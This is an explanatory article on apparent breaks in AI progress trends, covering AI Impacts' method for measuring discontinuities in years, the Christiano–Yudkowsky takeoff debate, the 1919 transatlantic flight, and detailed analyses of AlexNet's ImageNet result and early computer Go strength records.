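# Trend breaks in AI history: AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, image generation and ChatGPT

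## What counts as a break in a trend

Researchers usually measure progress in artificial intelligence with benchmarks, which are fixed tests, such as a set of labelled photographs, used to score successive systems. The scores form a trend over several years, which makes forecasting possible. Occasionally a system is, or seems to be, far from what the trend predicted. Six events between 2012 and 2022 have a reputation as breaks of this kind. AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. In 2020 the American company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods determine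 them. Programs that turn a written caption into a picture improved very quickly in 2021 and 2022. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had a million users within days.

People who forecast AI often cite these events but disagree about what they are evidence of. An apparent leap may mean that progress sped up, that someone began spending substantial money on a neglected problem, or that nobody had kept good records before. This disagreement led AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence on how AI might develop, to check other technologies for sudden leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that if advanced AI arrives in a large leap, it is more likely to come sooner than people predicted, to shift power abruptly and to be dangerous. People who expect a leap would also prepare differently from those who expect gradual progress.

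### Two views of AI progress

The argument predates all six events. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold gradually, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make the next. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later became the main defender of a related position and debated it at length with Yudkowsky in 2021.

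Christiano expects AI to improve along trends that can be extrapolated. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would change the world nearly as much. A very powerful system should therefore come before any overwhelming one. He forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he restates the first point as "it's easier to build a crappier version of something". He thinks the historical record favours the argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He answers several rival arguments the same way. For instance, an AI that improves itself would have a worse predecessor that improved itself more slowly.

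Yudkowsky argues that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. In a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), which he co-founded, he granted that one can always find something continuous in the history of an invention, but added, "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." One of his examples is a nuclear pile, which fizzles out if each neutron gives rise to 0.999 new neutrons but runs away at 1.001, though the two designs barely differ. Another is the Wright brothers, who built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

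Yudkowsky said that the kind of person persuaded by gradualist essays "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". Christiano answered that Yudkowsky was overestimating how far DeepMind's Go programs broke the trend. He guessed, though he admitted not knowing the details, that the strength of Go programs would look unremarkable when plotted against the money spent on them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about which quantities should improve smoothly. Christiano's claim covers things that many people are working hard and spending heavily to improve, such as the cost of carrying a passenger one mile. It does not cover the height that the first aeroplane reached, because hardly anyone was competing over that. He expects improvement to come more easily where earlier spending was small, so a well-funded newcomer to a field with little investment can leap ahead without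 contradicting his theory. Yudkowsky objects that technology rarely translates smoothly into effects on the world, whether or not the technology itself improved smoothly. An isolated example cannot settle this, because each side can describe it in its own terms, but a measurement at least makes clear what they disagree about.

### Counting the years

AI Impacts measures a leap by the number of years the earlier rate of progress would have needed to make the same advance. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019.

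Identifying a break in a trend starts with a quantity and its history. For cotton gins, the machines that pull seeds out of cotton, the quantity could be the pounds of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. The researchers chose whichever sensible quantity had usable records. For each date, they recorded the best value they were confident somebody had reached and left out values that were merely possible.

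The next step is to identify the prior trend, the curve that best fits the quantity up to the event. AI Impacts assumes the trend is linear or exponential unless the data very clearly follow another pattern. It also chooses how far back the trend should start. If a quantity stayed flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, AI Impacts would judge a new value in 1992 against the period since 1967. It estimates the slope as the average yearly progress between the first and last points of the chosen period, instead of fitting a line through all the points.

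The rest is arithmetic. Divide the size of the jump by the earlier yearly rate, then take away the time that really passed since the last record:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

In a made-up example from AI Impacts, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

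Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula gives zero if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day. The jump only returns the field to its earlier trend line, though people alive that day might well call it a revolution.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. Some records are so sparse or noisy that almost any new value would miss the trend line, so AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as robust only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear and that the new value clearly departed from it. Across 38 trends, ten events produced robust discontinuities of at least 100 years.

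Ten years is a high threshold for AI. If the best systems on some test had been halving their errors every two years, a new system would have to make about one thirty-second of the errors expected at that date to arrive ten years early. An advance worth four or five years falls well short of that and could still upset plans across the field, so with AI the number of years is more informative than whether the advance counts as a break.

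### What the number depends on

The same event can seem a much larger or smaller break in a trend depending partly on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the best system in a contest mislabels 40% of images in the first year, 32% in the second and 16% in the third. How far ahead of trend is the third-year winner?

| Scale | Earlier progress in a year | Third-year jump | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
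| Error rate (linear) | 8 points | 16 points | 1 |
| Logarithm of error rate | errors fall by a fifth | errors halve | 2.1 |
| Reciprocal (images per error) | 0.625 images | 3.125 images | 4 |

All three scales are legitimate. A straight line through the error rates is the simplest, but extending it gives an error rate of zero four years after the second contest, which is implausible. A straight line on the logarithmic scale means the error rate falls by the same fraction each year. The reciprocal of the error rate is the number of images a system handles per mistake, which may be closer to what users care about. AI Impacts tested AlexNet's result on all three, which is sensible when a quantity has a floor or a ceiling.

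The length of the record matters just as much. The invented contest has only two earlier points, so its trend rests on a single year's improvement. If luck had given the first winner a score of 36% instead of 40%, the yearly gain would be 4 points and the third-year system would be three years ahead on the linear scale instead of one. AI Impacts will not measure a point with fewer than two predecessors. Missing records from the years just before an event also make steady progress look like a leap.

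Even a long record may not settle which curve a trend follows, and the choice of curve can change the size of a break. The *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of the project by one of its main authors, noticed that warship size had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was 11 to 13 years early, based on the same measurement of its size.

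Whether something counts as a break also depends on which quantity is measured. AI Impacts puts the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, 2,085 years ahead of trend in the time needed to send a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. A letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable brought no progress on long messages. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost for a given explosive power, though the evidence was weak. With enough freedom to pick quantities, anyone can find a leap somewhere. AI Impacts excludes contrived quantities, such as the weekly seltzer deliveries to one street around the time a household there found a cheap grocery.

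Quantities that start from zero cause the most trouble. If no program could do a task at all until one could, the earlier rate of progress is zero, and dividing by it makes any success infinitely early. The logarithm of zero is also undefined. User counts for a brand-new product always have this problem. One solution is to use a related quantity that people could have measured earlier, such as partial scores or the use of older products of the same kind. Christiano predicted that he and Yudkowsky would disagree about such trends. He would say that a result fits the trend if one runs the trend backwards, and Yudkowsky would reply that "no one was measuring it before! you can't make up the trend in retrospect!" Christiano's answer was that nobody had measured it because, until a couple of years earlier, the new method was worse than the old one. A reconstructed trend is still evidence about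 how the technology developed, but it is poor evidence that anyone could have seen the event coming.

### Jumps and changes of slope

A discontinuity is a jump in the level of a quantity. A change of slope is a lasting shift in how fast the quantity changes. Either can happen without the other.

AI Impacts' land speed records are close to a pure case of changed slope. No record was as much as ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records, but around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the yearly gain rose from 1.8 miles per hour to 164. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, had both a jump and a change in slope. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace suspects that this combination is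 common. She found that sharp changes in rate very often coincide with a jump, but calls this a quick observation that still needs checking.

The difference between a jump and a change in rate matters a lot to a forecaster. If a goal is 20 years away at the current rate, a jump worth five years of progress, followed by a return to the old rate, brings it to 15 years away and makes everything later on the trend line arrive five years sooner too. If the rate instead triples with no jump, the goal arrives in under seven years, but nothing is visible on the day the rate changes. The formula for discontinuities detects the jump immediately. It detects the new rate only as later points accumulate above the old line, and AI Impacts waits for a third point before it starts a new trend.

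### The Atlantic crossing of 1919

In June 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, taking a converted Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) treats the flight as a record for average crossing speed.

Until then ships had held the record. Between 1841 and 1909 passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest crossing in regular service, and their best average speed rose from about 11 knots to about 26, or 0.22 knots a year. Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots, a gain of 80, which would have taken about 361 years at the liners' pace. Nearly ten years had passed since the last record, so the flight came 351 years early. If the liners' progress is treated as exponential growth of about 1.3% a year,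 the flight was about 101 years early. The data come from online sources that AI Impacts did not verify, but small errors in the ship speeds cannot remove the gap, because the Blue Riband records are dense and the flight was four times as fast as the best liner.

Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956. Nothing unusual happened to aircraft speed in 1919. The Wright brothers' Flyer could already reach about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the best liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have beaten the ship trend by only about six years, too little to count as a discontinuity.

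The first airplane flights covered a few hundred feet, and an Atlantic crossing needed a range of some 1,600 miles. The record for fastest crossing includes only vehicles that can get across, so for 16 years it did not reflect any gain in aircraft speed. Once aircraft could cross, all those gains entered the record together. The jump was as big as the speed lead aircraft had built up over ships by then, and it would have been bigger if they had first crossed later.

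The slope also changed. By 1945 the fastest crossing was 288 knots, a rise of about 7 knots a year since 1919, or some thirty times the liners' rate. AI Impacts notes that people had openly competed over ship speed, and takes its steady growth as weak support for the idea that leaps occur where people are paying less attention. That fits Christiano's expectation, though it is only one case.

Someone who followed the speed and range of aircraft would have had a fair idea of what was coming, but someone who watched only the liners would have been wrong by centuries. The Daily Mail had offered a large cash prize for the crossing, an idea that dates from 1913 according to Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought Over* (2017). The war suspended the contest, and several crews were preparing to fly once the war ended. Grace makes the same argument about the first intercontinental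 missile, in 1957. An unpowered projectile has to travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean, so the first rocket to enter that record had to be far faster than the aeroplanes of the day, and anyone who plotted rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

### Questions for each case

The 1919 crossing broke a clear trend in a long record. AI events often have neither a long record nor a clear trend, so for each of the six the first step is to establish what people were measuring beforehand, and for how long. Only then does it make sense to ask how far ahead of the trend the event was, and whether the answer holds on more than one scale.

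Whether a result broke a trend is a separate question from who was surprised by it. The public, specialists in the field and people who publish forecasts can react differently to the same result, as people who followed ocean liners and people who followed aircraft would have in 1919. Surprise is also easy to claim afterwards. When Yudkowsky said that people with gradualist views kept getting caught out, Christiano objected that the charge only makes sense if Yudkowsky's own view had predicted something. The same standard applies to the experts in each case, because a forecast recorded before the event is far better evidence than a later memory of surprise.

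## AlexNet and the ImageNet contest, 2012

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, began planning in 2006. She wanted pictures for every noun in English. Her group collected images from the web and paid online workers to check them. In 2010 she started a yearly contest using part of the collection.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each team received about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories and wrote a program that learned from them. The program then had to label 100,000 new photographs (150,000 in the first year) whose labels the organisers kept back. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, so "apple" is not really a wrong answer. The organisers therefore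 allowed five guesses per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. The organisers also tried a score that allowed only one guess, and another that penalised mistaking a dog for a ship more than mistaking one breed of dog for another. All the scores ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 they used only top-5 error.

### What AlexNet was

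Most programs in the early contests worked in stages, and people designed the early stages by hand. The program first described small patches of the photograph with a standard formula such as SIFT, which measures how strongly the edges in a patch run in each direction. It then merged the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers. Finally, a fairly simple classifier learned from the labelled photographs which lists go with which category. The 2010 winner, from the electronics company NEC and two American universities, and the 2011 winner, from Xerox's European research centre, both worked this way. The Xerox program merged its patch descriptions into a statistical summary called a Fisher vector.

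AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, where Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students and Geoffrey Hinton was their adviser. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how the network passes the colour values of the pixels through eight layers, without using hand-designed descriptions of image patches. The first five layers are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input and records where, and how strongly, each filter matches. The first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, and every later layer detects patterns in the output of the layer before it. The last three layers combine these patterns into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

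AlexNet learned its filters during training, starting from random numbers for its 60 million adjustable weights. After each small batch of photographs, a procedure called backpropagation worked out how much each weight had contributed to the errors, and the program adjusted every weight slightly to reduce them. After about 90 passes through the training photographs, many of the first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, much as SIFT does, and others to blobs of colour. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 consumer graphics cards. The machine stood in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history written for the Computer History Museum in California.

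Much of AlexNet's design was old. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) traces it to the neocognitron, a layered network that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on the visual system. Yann LeCun and colleagues later showed that backpropagation could train such networks. Researchers used them heavily in the 1990s, then largely dropped them for other methods. Researchers had also trained them on graphics cards before AlexNet. Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland did so with DanNet, a convolutional network that won four image recognition contests in 2011. Those contests used much smaller sets of images, and Hsu writes that the wins did not change the field. Krizhevsky had also already written code for training convolutional networks on graphics cards and used it on another small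 set of images.

The Toronto team measured the effect of several of their additions, and each reduced the top-5 error only slightly. Doubling the number of filters by using two graphics cards instead of one cut it by 1.2 percentage points. Evening out the strength of neighbouring signals cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised neighbouring outputs cut it by 0.3. The team ranked a simpler rule for each artificial neuron's output as the most important change because it made training several times faster. Without it, they could not have experimented with networks this large.

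These tests bear on Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version of an invention comes first. The full network had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 test photographs, so the half-size network on one card would have had an error of about 18%. The best published result by any other method was 25.7%. A cruder AlexNet would therefore have won too, and cruder relatives such as DanNet did exist. But no team had entered a large network of this kind before 2012, so the contest results show no intermediate step.

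### The winning errors

Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning errors for 2010 to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), whose network, ResNet, won that year.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
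| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | 47% |

The 2012 runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winning score of 2011. Without AlexNet, the winning score would not have improved that year. The next two teams had errors of 27.0% and 27.1%.

Part of this standstill may be an artefact, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added many dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. Chance in the choice of test photographs had little effect, because there were 100,000 of them. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated with 99.9% confidence that AlexNet's true error was between 16.0% and 16.8%.

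Accounts of the contest often give AlexNet's error as 15.3%. That result is also real, but it came from averaging seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on 15 million photographs from a much larger part of ImageNet. The 16.4% figure is fairer to compare with the others in the table for 2010 to 2014, because all of them used only the contest's own photographs.

### How many years the jump was worth

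AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies its usual formula to the first three winners. On the raw error rate, progress from 2010 to 2011 was 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet's gain over the 2011 winner was 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points, and one year had passed:

9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years

AI Impacts finds the other two scales more plausible, because moving from 50% wrong to 49% is easier than halving an error of 2%. On the logarithmic scale, the error went through log₂(28.2 ÷ 25.8) = 0.128 halvings between 2010 and 2011, and log₂(25.8 ÷ 16.4) = 0.654 between 2011 and 2012:

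0.654 ÷ 0.128 − 1 = 4.1 years

On the reciprocal scale, the three winners managed 3.55, 3.88 and 6.10 photographs per mistake. The earlier gain was 0.33 and AlexNet's was 2.22:

2.22 ÷ 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 years

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years and concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years on any of the scales.

The arithmetic is right, but the prior trend has only two points, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The earlier rate comes from the difference between the best result among eleven teams in 2010 and the best among four in 2011. The next table repeats the calculation with other numbers.

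| Errors used | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners: 28.2%, 25.8%, 16.4% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet with extra training data: 28.2%, 25.8%, 15.3% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| All on the 2010 test photographs: 28.2%, 25.7%, 17.0% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Xerox team's own pace: 33.6%, 25.8%, 16.4% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Invented 2010 winner: 26.6%, 25.8%, 16.4% | 10.8 | 13.8 | 18.1 |

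The categories don't change in the row for the 2010 photographs, because Krizhevsky and colleagues ran their network on the original test set. The row uses a one-year gap between the results, the same as between the contests. The estimates fall by about a year or less, so the new dog breeds do not explain the jump.

The other rows show how fragile the estimate is. Xerox came second in 2010 with an error of 33.6% and won in 2011, cutting its own error by 7.8 points in a year. At that pace, AlexNet was almost on schedule. The pace probably overstates what the field could do, since a team that starts behind can catch up by borrowing from the leaders. But if the first winner had scored 26.6% instead of 28.2%, a smaller change than many single ideas produced in those years, AlexNet would have been more than ten years early on all three scales. "Three to six years" is a fair summary of the best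 available numbers, but slightly different entrants could have made the figure much smaller or much larger.

### A steeper line after 2012

The error fell by 9% from 2010 to 2011, and by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015. The later rate halves the error in about sixteen months, compared with about eight years at the earlier rate.

The error rate fell by 36% in 2012, a little less than the average fall over the next three contests. On a logarithmic scale, then, 2012 was the first year of a faster trend, with no extra jump on top of it. On the raw scale, the error rate fell by 9.4 points in 2012 and then by 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1, so AlexNet looks like a one-off leap followed by a mild speed-up. The logarithmic version is more believable, because a program that is wrong 6.7% of the time cannot improve by 9.4 points.

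If the winning error had kept falling at its 2010 to 2011 rate on a logarithmic scale, it would have been about 18% in 2015. AlexNet reached its error rate 4.1 years before that trend would have. The 2013 winner was 6.9 years ahead of the trend, the 2014 winner 12.2 and the 2015 winner 18.2. The lead passed ten years in 2014, although no single contest had added more than about six.

The earlier rate is still the difference between two numbers, so the figure of 18 years is no more reliable than the figure of four. The change in rate is much more certain. If the rate had not changed, the 2010 winner would have had an error of about 43%, but its error was 28.2%. Even Xerox, which improved unusually quickly, cut its error by only 23% between the first two contests.

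Progress sped up partly because far more people were working on the problem. The contest drew 21 teams in its first three years combined, then 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. New ideas about network design also kept the trend going. Adding layers to a network usually helps, but Kaiming He and colleagues found that past a certain depth a plain network gets worse, even on the photographs it trains on. A plain network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18. They gave each group of layers a shortcut that carries its input past it, so that the group has to learn only a correction. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network made fewer errors than the 18-layer one, and the winning entry in 2015 used networks of up to 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.

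The error also fell between the yearly contests. *Batch Normalization* (2015), a paper on a method for speeding up training, lowered the best published error from 4.94% early that year to 4.82%, months before ResNet reached 3.57%.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) compares the speed-up in image recognition with human performance. Five people with no training in the task classified a median of 81% of photographs correctly. AlexNet was the first entrant to beat them, which AI Impacts estimates was at least 14 years after the first serious image classifiers. Russakovsky and colleagues provide a better human benchmark. One of their annotators practised on 500 photographs and then had an error rate of 5.1%, while a second, with less practice, had an error rate of 12.0%. Programs passed the better annotator in 2015, only three years after AlexNet.

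Progress then slowed. Some slowing was inevitable, because about 0.3% of the test set's labels are wrong and many photographs show several objects with no sign of which one the label refers to. GoogLeNet made about a quarter of its mistakes on photographs with several objects. Rapid progress lasted a few years on this benchmark, and we can't tell from the contest how long it would have lasted on a harder one.

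### A longer record: PASCAL VOC

ImageNet's two earlier years are a poor baseline, but PASCAL VOC, a European contest, had been running since 2005. It covered only 20 classes of object, such as cars, dogs and sofas. From 2009 on, its organisers reused the previous years' photographs, which let them compare methods from 2009 to 2012 on a single test set. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues made that comparison in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* and found important progress, though it was often less steady than one might expect.

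One of the PASCAL tasks, object detection, became the main test of AlexNet's significance. A detection program must draw a box around every object and name it. The usual score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding all the objects of a class without false alarms. Girshick and colleagues report general agreement that detection improved only slowly from 2010 to 2012, mostly through combinations of existing systems. This longer record suggests that the slow start of the ImageNet series, a 9% fall in error between the first two contests, was not an unlucky pause in a fast trend.

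According to the same paper, researchers at the 2012 ImageNet workshop vigorously debated the significance of AlexNet's result. The central question was whether success at naming the main object in a photograph would carry over to object detection on PASCAL. A network with 60 million weights needs many labelled examples, and PASCAL had few.

Girshick and colleagues settled the question with a system called R-CNN. A separate program proposed about 2,000 regions of each photograph that might contain an object. A copy of AlexNet, first trained on ImageNet and then adjusted on PASCAL's smaller set, turned each region into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier decided what the region showed. R-CNN scored 53.7 on the 2010 PASCAL test, while the best earlier system scored 40.4. Another earlier system had proposed regions in the same way but described them with hand-designed features.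 It scored 35.1, so most of R-CNN's lead of nearly 19 points over it must come from the learned features.

Girshick and colleagues do not list the record score for each year, so we can only guess how many years of progress R-CNN's jump represents. The most popular older detector scored 33.4. If the field had taken three years to climb the 7 points from there to 40.4, R-CNN's further 13.3 points would equal nearly six years of progress, before subtracting the time since the last record. That is close to the ImageNet estimates. If progress had been slower, as talk of a plateau suggests, the jump would equal more years.

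Using a convolutional network did not guarantee a good detector. ImageNet added a detection contest in 2013, and most of the entries used such networks, but their scores ranged from 1.0 to 22.6. The winner still relied on hand-designed colour features and used a network only to adjust its scores. R-CNN reached 31.4 on the same test soon afterwards, and the 2014 winner reached 43.9. The organisers had enlarged the training set in between, but Russakovsky and colleagues found that each addition of training data was worth only 1 to 4 points. Most of the gain came from better methods, and detection, like classification, improved as much in the years after the break as it had during it.

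### Who was surprised

AlexNet surprised most computer vision researchers. Hsu notes that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before it. Krizhevsky and colleagues republished their paper in 2017 with a prologue recalling that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, the reviewers thought, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky and colleagues also write that most researchers assumed a network given only pictures and labels would never learn to classify objects in natural photographs. The winners of an argument may exaggerate how wrong the other side was, but the papers researchers published and the methods they entered in the contest fit this account.

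Krizhevsky presented the result at a conference in Florence in October 2012. Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers were not convinced, while LeCun, who was in the room, called it a turning point.

The doubts did not last long. In the 2013 classification contest, nine of the 18 teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of that year's entries used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all did. An Oxford group that placed third in 2012 with Fisher vectors and an error of 27.0% came second in 2014 with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers and an error of 7.3%. The method would not have spread like this if AlexNet's result had been a fluke or if only its inventors could repeat it. According to the Entropic Thoughts blog post *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, new techniques rarely take over a field within a year.

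A smaller group had reason to expect a result like this. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving as they received more data, and in 2011, with ImageNet newly available, he persuaded Krizhevsky to try one on it. Anyone who followed networks trained on graphics cards had also seen DanNet win its four contests that year, though the wider field did not regard those contests as the real test. But the wins on small sets of images gave no way to calculate that a network would reach an error of 16% on ImageNet, and believing that networks would do well was not enough to predict when.

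The Toronto team wrote in the 2012 paper that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply by "waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics cards). Results did improve, with the error falling by more than a factor of four in three years. But the explanation was incomplete, because the gains also came from a new idea, ResNet's shortcuts.

The people involved have since given much of the credit to the data and hardware behind the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the "essential missing ingredient" was the labelled dataset that Li's group had built. Hsu also credits the hardware. Nvidia had released CUDA, its system for programming graphics cards to do general calculation, in 2007. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that many people were sceptical of CUDA when Nvidia announced it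 and that ImageNet drew little attention in its first couple of years. Hinton summarised the work for the museum by saying that Sutskever wanted to try it, Krizhevsky got it working, and "I got the Nobel Prize", a remark Hsu quoted in 2025.

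## AlphaGo and the strength of Go programs, 2015 to 2017

ImageNet had only two results before AlexNet from which to draw a trend. Computer Go had decades of results, but of much poorer quality.

Go is a board game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can take a handicap, which means placing several stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. Each stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank.

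### Programs before AlphaGo

A chess program lists the possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why this method failed in Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn, but a Go player can have more than 250, so the tree of moves grows too fast to search. Scoring is an even bigger problem, because a chess program can add up the values of the pieces, while the worth of a Go stone depends on all the others and on which groups will survive.

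Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), programs were better than human beginners by 1987, though the early data are poor because programs rarely played in rated tournaments. Nick Wedd, who ran the website computer-go.info, listed well-publicised games between people and leading programs from 1986 to 2017. In 1997 the program HandTalk won a prize for beating teenage trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap. The same sponsor offered a larger prize for winning with nine stones, which no program ever won.

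Around 2005 researchers found a way for programs to choose moves without scoring positions. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it wins 73% of the random games that begin with one move and 54% of those that begin with another, the first move is probably better. The program keeps the results in a tree of positions and extends the tree furthest along the moves that have done well, while still trying some moves it has seldom tried. It usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10.

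The French programmer Rémi Coulom developed this combination of random games and tree search for his program Crazy Stone, which won its first tournament in January 2006. Other programmers soon copied the method, which runs well on many processors at once. Wedd notes that faster hardware, which had done little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, now helped again.

### The record against professionals

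Wedd's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, puts these games on one scale. He assumed that one amateur rank equals one stone, one professional rank equals a third of a stone, and a 9-dan professional is as strong as a 9-dan amateur. He counted a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½, so a program that beats a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap is playing at about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan. The table applies his conversion to some of the most notable wins over professionals.

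| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap | Strength shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones | 0.2 dan |
| February 2009 | MoGo (one win in four) | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 stones | 2.5 dan |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | 3.5 dan |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 stones | 5.5 dan |
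| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2 dan | none | 6.7 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo (four wins in five) | Lee Sedol, 9 dan | none | 9 dan |

Go programs gained about 1.5 ranks a year from 2008 to 2012 and then almost stopped improving. Their ranks on KGS, an online Go server, followed the same pattern. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012), a blog post by Chris Ball forwarded to a mailing list, gives Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012. Weeks later one version of Zen reached 6 dan. In the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years, but none did. Crazy Stone and Zen were still 6 dan when DeepMind tested them against AlphaGo. In March 2015 Cho Chikun gave Crazy Stone a three-stone handicap and won.

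Wedd lists several weaknesses in his data. The hardware ranges from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors. The human ranks come from national and online systems that differ considerably. The "leading" program in a match may have been a rank or so weaker than the best of its day. Many entries are single games. People can also learn to exploit a particular program. In 1998 Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur who later worked on the Go program Fuego, gave the well-regarded program Many Faces of Go 29 stones and still won. Wedd thinks this problem is smaller after 2008, because programs that use random games are less predictable.

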